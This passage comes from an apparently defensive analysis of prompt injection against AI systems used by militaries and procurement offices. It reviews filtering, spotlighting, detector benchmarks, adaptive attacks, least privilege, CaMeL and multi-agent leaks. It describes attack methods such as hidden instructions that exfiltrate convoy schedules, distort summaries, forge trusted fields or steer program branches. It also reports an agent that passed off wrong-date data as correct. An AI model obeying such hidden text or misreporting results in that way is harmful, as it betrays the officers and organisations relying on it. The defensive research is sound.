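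A firmer difference is that people vary, while copies of a model are identical. A trick that works on one clerk may fail on the next, but a hidden instruction that works in one headquarters may well work in every other that uses the same model in the same way. If the model is on sale, an attacker can also test the trick privately first. In any case, the comparison with people supports the NCSC's conclusion. According to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*, OpenAI likens prompt injection to scams, which people can reduce but not eliminate. Banks haven't eliminated fraud either, so they limit how much money one deceived cashier can pay out.

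Training does help. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page that contained a hidden order to upload a secret file. The ordinary form of this attack succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model tested but one, where it succeeded in 26%. But a new kind of attack succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts. The models were OpenAI products from 2025, and later ones may do better, but the pattern suggests that training had taught the tested models to recognise familiar attacks rather than to keep track of who an instruction came from.

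Even a 2% success rate is a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, so repeating a line that has failed may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula suggests. Training may be enough for a recruiter who worries about the occasional dishonest candidate, but it is much less reassuring against a hostile intelligence service with a year to prepare.

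The strongest objection to the NCSC's argument is that future designs may separate instructions from data. One existing design, StruQ, puts them in separate parts of the input and trains a model to follow only the instructions. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that this requires retraining the model and changing its interface, which is difficult for a customer who uses a supplier's closed model. Another design, ASIDE, marks data tokens by giving them different numbers from instruction tokens as they enter the model, so an attacker can't forge the marking by typing it.

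Pant and colleagues treat ASIDE as an exception to their proof, but their own reasoning gives grounds for doubt. They argue elsewhere that even perfect knowledge of a token's position in the prompt wouldn't stop the token from influencing the model's decisions. An unforgeable mark also only gives the model information, and the model still has to learn to respect it. Designs in which a separate program authorises every action are more promising here because they don't rely on the model to separate instructions from data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists such programs among the possible solutions, along with blocks of data that the model could read but never act on.

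A complete separation would also hinder some legitimate work. A mechanic may want an agent to follow the instructions in a repair manual. The software would then have to decide which instructions to follow, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this as an unsolved research problem. It also points out that false data can mislead an agent even if the agent follows no outside instructions. For example, a bidder who invents a delivery date may win the contract without telling the model to do anything.

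Even the sceptics are unsure how strong a claim they can make in light of these objections. Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection unsolvable, but then admit that nobody knows whether a model with a single channel could be immune. The evidence better supports the second statement. Researchers may eventually find a solution, but armed forces choosing systems now have only models with no proven separation between instructions and data.

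### A closed network that reads captured documents

Outsiders can get a prompt injection onto a classified network that has no internet connection, because the network's own users copy outside documents onto it. For example, an intelligence unit might capture a laptop, copy its 2,000 documents onto such a network and ask a model to summarise them. One of those documents could contain a hidden instruction from the enemy to leave out a certain bridge.

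Isolation still helps because it stops the model from sending secrets to an outside address. Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli cyberwarfare unit, told Defense News in an article that Marine Corps Times carried that an injection under such restrictions is like an insider locked in one room. That insider can still lie to everyone else in the room. In the bridge case, the summary leaves out the bridge, but nothing leaves the network and no alarm sounds. A reader is unlikely to notice the omission without already knowing about the bridge. Forged papers have to convince somebody, but the injected instruction can distort the summary of 1,999 genuine documents even if no person ever reads the instruction.

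David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, which is harder on a closed network because they can't see the results. But they may be able to practise elsewhere, because several companies that have agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks also sell language models to the public. An enemy could perfect the text on a commercial product and then plant it on twenty laptops. Isolating a network therefore protects secrets much better than it prevents false summaries. One inexpensive precaution is to run an ordinary keyword search for bridges over the original files, since text in the documents can't make the search skip a match.

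### Allies who train a model together

The allied case shows why it matters to use the term precisely. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) considers allies who build a model by federated learning. Each country trains the same starting model on its own documents, which never leave the country, and sends back only the changed weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A server combines these weights into a new common model, and the cycle repeats.

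Lee and colleagues describe four threats to a model shared between allies and present all of them as prompt injection. A member country might question the model until it reveals another country's secrets, use the model while withholding its own data, distort the model's judgement about a particular theatre of war, or spread false information through it. The last threat begins when the attacker alters training inputs, which is data poisoning. Lee and colleagues distinguish poisoning from prompt injection, which they say interferes with a model after deployment. Withholding data breaks the bargain between allies, but it isn't prompt injection either.

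Each problem needs its own remedy. Cleaning the documents that reach a prompt does not remove a falsehood the model has already learned. Secrets can leak because a model can memorise parts of its training text and cannot reliably check which country's officer is asking. Allies could reduce this risk by keeping their most sensitive secrets out of the training data and storing them in a database that checks the user's clearance.

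Lee and colleagues propose countermeasures including simulated attacks by one set of models on another, continuous monitoring by further models, and joint drafting of security policy, all with human experts involved. The simulated attacks are a sensible way to find weaknesses, but theirs is a perspective paper, and they did not measure whether any of the countermeasures work. The monitoring models would also have to read the hostile text, which could mislead them too.

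Freestone advises armies to train models only on data that their own institutions have vetted. Members of a federation can't follow this advice, because they federate to avoid showing one another their data. They have to trust each other's vetting or test the shared model after every round of training. A general test could easily miss a falsehood that appears only when someone asks about one harbour.

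## What filtering and marking inputs can achieve

Even if a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data, its operators control which text reaches it and in what form. Input-level defences use that control to restrict, clean, screen or mark text before or while the model reads it. They are cheap, most work with a closed commercial model, and in some tests they stop more than half of attacks. They are much less effective when documents are long or when attackers can learn from failed attempts.

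### Before the text reaches the model

Consider again the ten bids that a procurement office wants a model to compare, one of them with a hidden instruction.

The office can begin by setting its software to accept files only from registered bidders and only in permitted formats, and to record the sender alongside the text. *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yeo and Choi, 2025) lists such allowlists and origin tags among the defences at the point where text enters a system. The office can also ask for price and delivery date in form fields that accept only a number and a date, which leave no room for an instruction. These checks are the most dependable input-level measures because they don't involve guessing what a text means. But the attacker may be a registered bidder, and an intelligence unit with a captured laptop can't choose who wrote the files on it.

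Cleaning removes text hidden from human readers. The software extracts the visible text, drops comments and invisible characters, and replaces lookalike letters with standard ones, a step called normalisation. It can also remove white text on a white page by turning each page into an image and reading it back with character recognition. It should also remove imitations of the markers the application uses to separate parts of a prompt. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines this step, since the software that assembles the prompt determines whether forged markers reach the model intact.

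A mismatch between the visible and stored text is enough to justify an alert. Many scanned documents legitimately carry an invisible text layer, so the software has to compare the two versions rather than just detect a second one. Cleaning does not remove an instruction written in the visible text on page 40 of a document.

Yeo and Choi claim that cleaning inputs significantly strengthens a model's defences, but they didn't compare results with and without it. Their set-up removed web-page comments and some common attack phrases before the models read a page, and injections still succeeded against four of the eight models, all of them now old.

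Blocking known phrases works like an early spam filter, with software flagging any document that contains wording from a list of typical attacks. The method is fast, and an officer can see why it flagged a file. It catches copied attacks, but *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that detectors have more trouble with malicious text written in the professional vocabulary of the surrounding document. A phrase list will also flag a harmless training manual about prompt injection.

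A classifier can recognise malicious wordings that are not on any list. Its developers train a small model on many texts labelled harmless or malicious. The model then scores each new document, and the software flags those above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more honest bids. Another kind of detector gives a separate model a simple task along with the document, and flags the document if the model fails to complete the task. Some systems then cut out the suspect passage so that the office can still use the rest.

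Rewriting doesn't require finding the passage that contains the commands. A model paraphrases all outside text in neutral language, in the hope that any commands in it won't be followed. *PARSE* (2026) points out that this also rewrites legitimate statements of authority, which matters if the document is a contract.

### Marking outside text as data

Marking keeps the outside text and indicates to the model where it came from. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) introduced a family of such methods, called spotlighting.

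The simplest way to mark outside text is to put delimiters before and after it. In the version that *RAISED* (2026) describes, the developer tells the model that tool outputs will appear between double angle brackets and that it must not follow instructions inside them. Software then wraps every tool output in those brackets. A stronger form spreads the mark through the text, for instance by replacing every space with a special character. Encoding goes further by converting the text into a code that a capable model can read but that no longer looks like ordinary prose. Developers often add a reminder of the task after the outside text, which is called sandwiching.

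Google tried a version that inserted a special token every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of e-mails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text, while mostly preserving the quality of summaries. So the mark seems to have helped more by disrupting the attack than by labelling it, which fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models rely more on a passage's style than on its tag. Google's researchers also expected the method to work poorly in some languages, which is a concern for anyone who reads foreign documents.

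*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) reports that spotlighting cut attack success from over 50% to below 2% in the original tests, though its inventors warned that an attacker who knows a fixed mark can forge it. A developer can prevent this by choosing a new random mark for every prompt, but the defence still works only if the model takes the mark into account.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes this last point formally. It treats marking as an injective function, meaning that two different texts never receive the same marked form, so marking can always be reversed. For any way a model might react to raw text, there is therefore a possible model that reacts to the marked text in the same way. This means marking guarantees security only if the model never obeys marked text. The proof doesn't establish that assumption, and developers can gather evidence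 for it only by testing the actual model.

Training a model to act on the marks goes beyond the input level because it changes how the model responds to its input. One method, the instruction hierarchy, trains a model to give the developer's text priority over the user's, and the user's text priority over text from tools. The supplier usually has to do this training, and the customer has to test the model again whenever the supplier changes it.

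Narrower training can help too. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Suri and McCrae, 2025) reports attacks on three small models trained only to summarise product reviews. The attacks succeeded in 10% to 25% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 100% for GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on the same task. The small model that wrote the best summaries was also the easiest to hijack.

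### Results against fixed attacks

A fixed test uses the same attacks on every defence, so the results are easy to compare. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared five defences for agents that use a computer's command line, on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, chosen because agents were especially vulnerable there. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time on average across five models. An explicit warning in the instructions reduced this rate to 14.3%, and delimiters reduced it to about 26%. Rewriting reduced it only to about 42%, and made two of the models easier to attack. Two commonly used safety classifiers left it at 44%, but they were built to recognise harmful chat rather than injections.

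The same warning raised completion of ordinary tasks by 42 percentage points for one Gemini model and lowered it by 17 points for one Gemma model. An office therefore can't use another customer's results to predict how a defence will affect its own system.

Document length also matters. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested papers, CVs, code changes and e-mail threads that ran from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The main attack used text written as if it came from someone in authority. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases without a defence and in 90% to 100% with delimiters. A warning in the instructions also made almost no difference, though it had been the best measure in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Cutting out suspect passages lowered the success rate to between 32% and 56%.

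Delimiters also barely helped the same model on three older test sets with short texts, so length isn't the only reason they did poorly. The clearest evidence that length matters comes from a version of the model trained to resist injection, against which attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on the short test sets but 78% of the time on the long documents. The tasks differed too, so length may not explain the whole gap. Larger and newer models are also vulnerable to the attack, which succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.6 in 61% of cases.

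Liu and colleagues also tested nine detectors, and most failed by flagging nearly everything or missing nearly everything. The table shows five that fell between these extremes on at least one task.

| Detector | Harmless CVs flagged | Attacks in CVs missed | Harmless e-mail threads flagged | Attacks in e-mail missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0% | 45% | 0% | 85% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 42% | 1% | 98% |
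| Attention Tracker | 35% | 0% | 43% | 21% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 99% | 0% | 77% | 14% |

PIShield looks usable for CVs, since it caught just over half of the attacks without a false alarm. But it caught only 15% of the attacks in e-mail, a difference that a supplier's single accuracy figure would hide.

### Results against attackers who learn

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack to get around it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that such attackers defeated most of twelve published defences.

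Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, measured how long individual defences last. They put three secrets into the instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, switched off its built-in safety filters and tested it in nine setups, one of which had no defence. A second copy of the model played a user trying to extract the secrets. It made ten attempts per round and used the replies to plan the next round. After 25 rounds, every defence that didn't check the model's output had begun to leak, but none had failed completely.

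The defences did much worse in the longer runs. A phrase list combined with a classifier held for 39 rounds before the attacker got nearly everything, and delimiters held for 84. Security rules at both the beginning and end of the prompt lasted longest of the single measures, at 277 rounds. In the short test, that defence had leaked in only 0.4% of attempts and its worst leak scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its worst score eventually reached 0.95. The paper gives only one breaking point for each defence, so luck may have affected the exact order.

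Deep and colleagues conclude that only a filter on the model's output held up against attack, but one of their results is more favourable to the other defences. When they combined every defence except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10, and a complete secret counts for 0.30, so the scoring registered no complete secrets. However, it would have missed a secret that the model reworded or encoded, and the experiment covered only a user's direct attacks, not instructions hidden in documents. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells such tests.

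*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) comes closer to the procurement office's problem, because in many of its 21 scenarios the attacker controls part of the material that a model must assess. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests. If only the first attempt counted, attackers won at most 1% of the contests. With up to 15 attempts, they won 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rate was still rising at the 15th attempt.

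Part of that increase came from learning, not just repetition. In a separate comparison, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. With the same number of attempts but without that history, it won none of 36.

An attacker whose document is captured and read on a closed network can't see the model's reply, so he has to rely on attacks he has practised elsewhere. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The inputs succeeded again in 67% of trials against the same model and in 12% against a different one. Hiding which model reads the documents from an enemy therefore gives some protection, but it isn't reliable, since inputs developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

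A simple input-level measure still helped against these adaptive attackers. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the model to prefer the original task when later additions contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the attackers' success rate fell from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios that relied on invented authority, successes fell from 23 in 90 contests to none, but in a scenario about protecting a secret they stayed at 18 in 45.

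Developers can run this sort of test on their own products. *MINE* (2026) describes a defence that removes suspect passages, and tests it against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one version of a set of questions about documents and 23.20% on another. These figures are more informative than a claim of near-zero success against old attacks, though an independent attacker might succeed more often than the developers did.

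The problem extends beyond input-level measures. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested several defences, most of which operate elsewhere in the system. Under adaptive attack, none combined strong security with strong performance at ordinary tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* warns that researchers could repeat an earlier mistake if they trust fixed tests of deterministic safeguards.

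Fixed tests remain useful for checking quickly whether an update has broken something. If a defence fails against attacks that anyone can download, testers don't need to try more difficult ones. A pass shows only that the defence stops those attacks, so the office still has to pay someone to attack the complete system for weeks.

### False statements without instructions

A false claim, such as an invented delivery date, can mislead a model without giving it an instruction. Wang and colleagues distinguish such claims from prompt injection by asking what the writer of a text has the right to decide. A job candidate may describe his own qualifications, truthfully or not, but he may not tell the recruiter to hire him or claim that the personnel department has already approved him. On this definition, only the instruction to hire him and the claim of approval are prompt injection.

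Filters that look for instructions can't be expected to catch an invented delivery date in a bid. Marking the bid as data doesn't help much either, because the model is supposed to use that data, including the date. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* makes the same point about digital investigations, where a suspect may plant a false explanation on his own computer. A detector that checks whether a text takes over a spare model won't flag such an explanation, because it can mislead the model without taking it over.

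Such lies don't always work. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. The long-standing remedy for a false delivery date is to check it against another source, such as the bidder's record on earlier contracts.

### When a defence removes what the user needs

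Military documents contain many instructions. A message on a captured phone that reads "ignore the earlier order and hold the bridge" may resemble an attack on the model, but it may also be the most important sentence on the phone. If a filter deletes it to protect the model, the analyst gets a misleading picture of what the phone contained.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models lose such content. The researchers inserted questions into texts that a model had to translate, edit or search. For example, a model might be asked to list every university in a document that contains the added question "What state is Stanford University in?" If it answers "California", it has obeyed the inserted text. If it includes Stanford in its list, it has correctly treated the question as data. If it leaves Stanford out, it has ignored the question. Ordinary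 security tests count the last two results as equally good.

They tested 48 configurations of models and defences on 1,168 such examples. Security was the share of examples in which the model didn't obey the inserted text, and fidelity was the share in which it didn't ignore that text. No configuration scored high on both. Llama 3.3 70B reached 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security. A defence called SecAlign raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. Another defence, DefensiveTokens, raised the share of examples in which a smaller Llama model ignored the text from 8% to 54%.

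The attacks in this study were fixed, and the defences mostly relied on training rather than filtering, so the figures don't show how much a particular filter would lose. The general problem applies even more directly to filters, because the model can't process a passage that a filter has deleted.

Hermon and colleagues derive a rule for when to delete a suspicious passage. Let α be the probability that the passage is an attack. Keeping it has an expected harm of α × C_sec, where C_sec is the harm from a successful attack. Deleting it has an expected harm of (1 − α) × C_fid, where C_fid is the harm from losing genuine content. Deletion has less expected harm if α is greater than C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

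If losing a genuine order would do nine times as much harm as a successful injection, the threshold for deletion is 0.9, and the software should keep a passage with a 50% chance of being an attack. If an agent can send messages outside the headquarters, a successful injection might instead do nine times as much harm as losing a genuine order. The threshold would then be 0.1, and the software should delete the same passage.

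The rule assumes that someone can estimate α and both costs, which is hard to do for a captured message. It also leaves out a better option that is often available, which is for the software to withhold the passage from the model and show it to a linguist with a warning. Some of the loss is also avoidable. Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model to process suspicious text rather than ignore it. On an editing task not used in this training, the share of ignored text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, while obedience stayed below 1%.

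### Alerts, attempts and layers

An accurate detector can still raise an unmanageable number of alerts. Suppose a headquarters processes a million documents a day, ten of them malicious, and its detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It would catch about ten attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alert in a thousand would be real. At two minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 42 people working eight-hour shifts every day. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

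Ordinary tests are too small to establish such a low rate. PIShield raised no false alarms on the 400 documents that Liu and colleagues used, 100 of each of four kinds. That is a good result, but it is still statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.75%, which would mean 7,500 false alarms a day. A headquarters could learn more by running a detector silently on its own traffic for a month before anyone has to respond to its alerts.

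Small success rates add up over many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, half the rate in the earlier example, an attacker has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A defence that lowers the chance per attempt to 0.1% reduces this figure to about 10% and raises the average number of attempts needed from 100 to about 1,000. The calculation assumes that attackers learn nothing from failure, and the comparison by Jain and colleagues shows that this can be far from true.

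Independence is just as important when an office uses two filters. If each misses 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, the pair misses 0.01%, or one attack in 10,000. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 1%. The pair's miss rate is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed attacks that the second filter also misses. If that share is one half, the pair misses 0.5%, which is 50 times the rate for independent filters.

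Filters that examine the same wording will probably share many failures. The phrase list and classifier that Deep and colleagues combined failed sooner than any other defence in their long runs. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that work by different mechanisms, so that an attacker has to evade all of them at once. For the bids, a check for hidden text and a classifier for visible wording will probably fail more independently than two classifiers with similar training data. The office should measure how many attacks both filters miss rather than assume the number is small. It should also count both filters' false alarms, because two independent filters that each flag 1% of harmless documents together flag almost 2%.

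### What a case for deployment can claim

Those making a case for deployment may claim that these defences reduce successful attacks, provided they state where and against whom. "The filter stops 95% of attacks" is too broad. The office could instead report how often its chosen model, with delimiters and a warning, obeyed injected text when skilled testers spent three weeks attacking it with bids of realistic length. Alongside this figure, it should report how much genuine content the model lost.

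It may also claim that attacks will take more effort. The paragraph Jain and colleagues added forced attackers to replace invented authority with another tactic, and each such change takes work. The extra work may be enough to discourage a dishonest bidder, but a foreign intelligence service has the resources to do it.

Early warning may be the most valuable contribution. Even a mediocre detector can expose a persistent attacker. If it has a 50% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all of ten attempts is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Once the office detects one attempt, it can re-examine everything from the same sender. This helps only if staff can find the real alerts among the false ones, and the detector can't catch attempts that the attacker made privately before sending the document.

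None of this supports a guarantee that every attack will be stopped. A filter that catches 99% of malicious documents would still miss about one every ten days if ten arrived each day, and it could miss more once attackers adapt. The case for deployment should therefore assume that the model will sometimes read and obey a hostile instruction, and show that the harm would be tolerable when it does. If the office can't show this for its bids, a better classifier won't be enough to justify deployment.

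## Limiting what a misled model can do

When hostile text gets past the filters and misleads the model, the harm depends on what the model can do at that moment. David C suggests judging each tool by the worst that could happen if an attacker used it directly. An attacker gains little from a model that can only write text for one reader, but a model that can search files and send e-mail gives him roughly what a stolen login would.

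### An assistant that reads foreign reports

Suppose a liaison office at a headquarters receives 40 reports a day from partner forces, many of them quoting local officials and news sites. An AI assistant summarises the reports and drafts messages about them. In its first version, it can search the office's shared drive and send e-mail to any address. One report contains a hidden line telling it to find next week's convoy schedule and send it to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, the enemy gets the schedule. The same permissions would let it write to a colleague in an officer's name.

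Least privilege means giving a system only the access its current task requires. A model summarising a report needs that report and somewhere to put the summary. In the second version, software gives the model one report at a time, in a fresh prompt, with no tool for searching files. The model writes the message text, and an ordinary program delivers it to four named officers in the headquarters. The hidden line may still mislead the model, but the model can't reach the schedule or choose an address. Unlike a filter, this protection works just as well against wording nobody has seen before.

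David C passes on a rule for setting such limits, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The partner force isn't allowed to search the office's drive, so the model shouldn't be able to either while the partner's report is in its prompt. If the report quotes a news site, the model should have only the privileges that the office would give to both the partner force and the site. These limits have to stay in place for as long as the report, or anything derived from it, remains in the prompt.

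An assistant that inherits all its user's rights breaks this rule. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) treat the user's rights as the most an assistant should have, and say developers should reduce them as far as they can. An assistant that reads strangers' e-mail with a colonel's access would be another confused deputy, because an e-mail could trick it into misusing that access.

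The second version of the liaison assistant nearly satisfies the rule, because the partner could already e-mail the four officers. But his words now reach them as a summary from their own office, which an attacker could exploit in several ways.

An attacker can falsify the summary, as in the earlier case where a summary written on a closed network left out a bridge. Access limits cannot prevent this, because the office has authorised the model to write the summary.

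An attacker can also try to manipulate the officers, for instance with a sentence asking them to approve a request or ignore an alert. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore warn against treating internal e-mail as safe, because restricting the recipients stops secrets from leaving but does not prevent this kind of deception. If an officer's own assistant has wider rights and reads the message, a hidden instruction copied into it could still succeed there. An attacker can also waste the officers' time by making the model mark every report as urgent.

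Leaks are now a smaller problem because the model can read only the report. The risk grows again if the office lets the assistant use the office's files to answer partners. A misled model could then hide a secret in invisible characters or a link's address, even in a reply to the correct person. Software can remove both, but it can't recognise every way of hiding a secret in ordinary sentences.

### Planning before reading

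The second version is too limited for some useful work. An officer might say, "Find the engineer named in today's partner report and send him our crossing timetable." To do this, the assistant must read the report, open the timetable file and send an e-mail to an address taken from the report.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, addresses such cases. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model reads only the officer's request and a description of the available tools. It then writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that opens the report, extracts the engineer's address, opens the timetable and sends it to that address. The planning model writes the whole program before anything opens the report, and it never sees the report's text.

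An interpreter, ordinary software rather than a model, runs the program line by line. It opens the report and stores the text as a variable. To extract the address, it passes the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, here an e-mail address. The interpreter stores the answer as another variable without showing it to the planner. A hidden order in the report to send the whole drive to the enemy has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the report can't add one.

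The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the enemy's address instead of the engineer's. The program would then follow its plan but send the timetable to the wrong person. To prevent this, the interpreter labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and values derived from other values inherit their labels. Before each tool call, a short function written in advance, called a policy, checks the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. If the enemy isn't among the timetable's permitted readers, the software refuses to send the timetable to them, even if the hidden text has misled either model.

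CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues, some of whom work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. One example rule is that nobody may cut a computer off from the network without approval from the incident response team. CaMeL alone might not catch a missing approval until after a long analysis of the incident. The added software maps every path the program could take and tests whether approval comes before isolation on all of them. If it doesn't, the planner gets the path that breaks the rule as feedback and tries again. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

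### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan, but only if the request itself is trustworthy. If an officer copies a paragraph from the report into his request, the planner treats any instruction hidden in it as the officer's.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that the policies must be correct, and that individually permitted flows can still cause a leak when combined. For example, one policy might let the assistant copy the timetable into a planning folder, and another might let it share that folder with partners. Together, these policies let the assistant send the timetable abroad unless the timetable's own label stays attached to it and the second policy checks that label.

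An attacker can also influence which of the planned actions the program takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Suppose the plan is to alert the engineers if a report mentions damage to a bridge, and otherwise to file the report. Hidden text that makes the quarantined model answer "no damage" causes the program to file the report without alerting the engineers, even though the attacker has added no step to the plan. Hidden text can also cause a false summary, because the quarantined model still has to read the report.

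Separating the planner from the text is thus only part of the protection. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks in which outsiders write text that contains no instructions but imitates trusted information, such as the field that shows who sent a message. Against an agent running on GPT-5.2 with no added defence, 49.1% of 108 such attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of attacks using the more familiar injected instructions. With CaMeL's separation but no policies, 25.0% succeeded. The normal version with policies did little better, at 23.1%, because a programming error removed the labels from values that the quarantined model had extracted. Only a strict version stopped every attack. The protection therefore depends on the code that enforces it, and an army should test that code as well as the model.

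The guarantee can also fail when agents pass work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without data policies. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details, and planted an instruction in the database to e-mail the details to an outsider. The coordinating agent and the database agent kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner read the planted instruction as part of that request. The messaging agent then e-mailed the details to the outsider as well.

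Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every such system with more than one agent and a source of untrusted data has some request for which this can happen, because one agent can always be asked to read outside data and use it to write another agent's instructions. To prevent this, they send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, with an interpreter that refuses any instruction derived from a tool's output. Across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent individually, and never with separate channels. The attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the results are weak evidence of protection against an attacker who adapts.

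### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to keep untrusted text from influencing an agent's decisions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for doing this. Each limits what an agent can do after it has read such text, so the user gives up some functionality.

| Pattern | How the agent works | What the user loses | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from preset actions and never sees the results | Any request the developers didn't foresee | Nothing from within the results; a hostile request can trigger the wrong action |
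| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Changes of course along the way | Alter the content of an action, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that can't be split up by document | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | A planner handles outside text only as sealed values, which a model without tools reads | A planner that can react to the text | Falsify the values |
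| Code, then execute | The planner first writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Steps the planner didn't foresee | Falsify the data the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that fit the user's wording | Influence the search made before the removal |

The liaison office could use map-reduce to sort its 40 reports. A separate model would read each report and choose one of eight regions, and ordinary software would reject any other answer. A hostile report could end up in the wrong pile, but it couldn't affect the other 39. A choice among eight regions carries at most three bits of information, which is too little to pass an instruction to another model. It also leaves out details such as a warning that a bridge will hold only until the river rises, so an officer would still have to read the report.

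A fixed list of actions is weaker protection than it looks if the actions are broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent whose plan only lets it find and move files. Hidden text could still get it to find a sensitive file and move it to a public network drive. Developers therefore have to limit both the tools an agent may use and the files and folders those tools can access. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, because no single one is likely to be enough for every threat.

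### What the restrictions cost

Full protection can sharply reduce how many tasks an agent completes. In the false-data tests on GPT-5.2, the agent completed 86.5% of 96 ordinary office tasks without CaMeL and 36.5% with the strict version, which treats a value as untrusted even if untrusted text only influenced which branch of the program set it. The researchers had also extended the policies to cover the final answer to the user, so these results don't show how much CaMeL in its normal form reduces task completion.

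Planning ahead without data policies reduces task completion less. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, gave five models 112 industrial maintenance tasks, which a coordinating agent divided among four specialists. Protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separate channels between agents reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. The tasks and models differ from those in the false-data tests, but the gap between the two sets of results suggests that tracking data reduces task completion more than planning ahead does.

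Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. An unrestricted agent that reads one file and finds it needs another can open it, while a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that. Some failures were harder to notice. When a specialist agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the coordinating program continued as if the dates were correct. In high-stakes work this is worse than a refusal, because after a refusal the officer at least knows to do the job himself. A program can reduce the problem by comparing the dates it requested with the dates it received.

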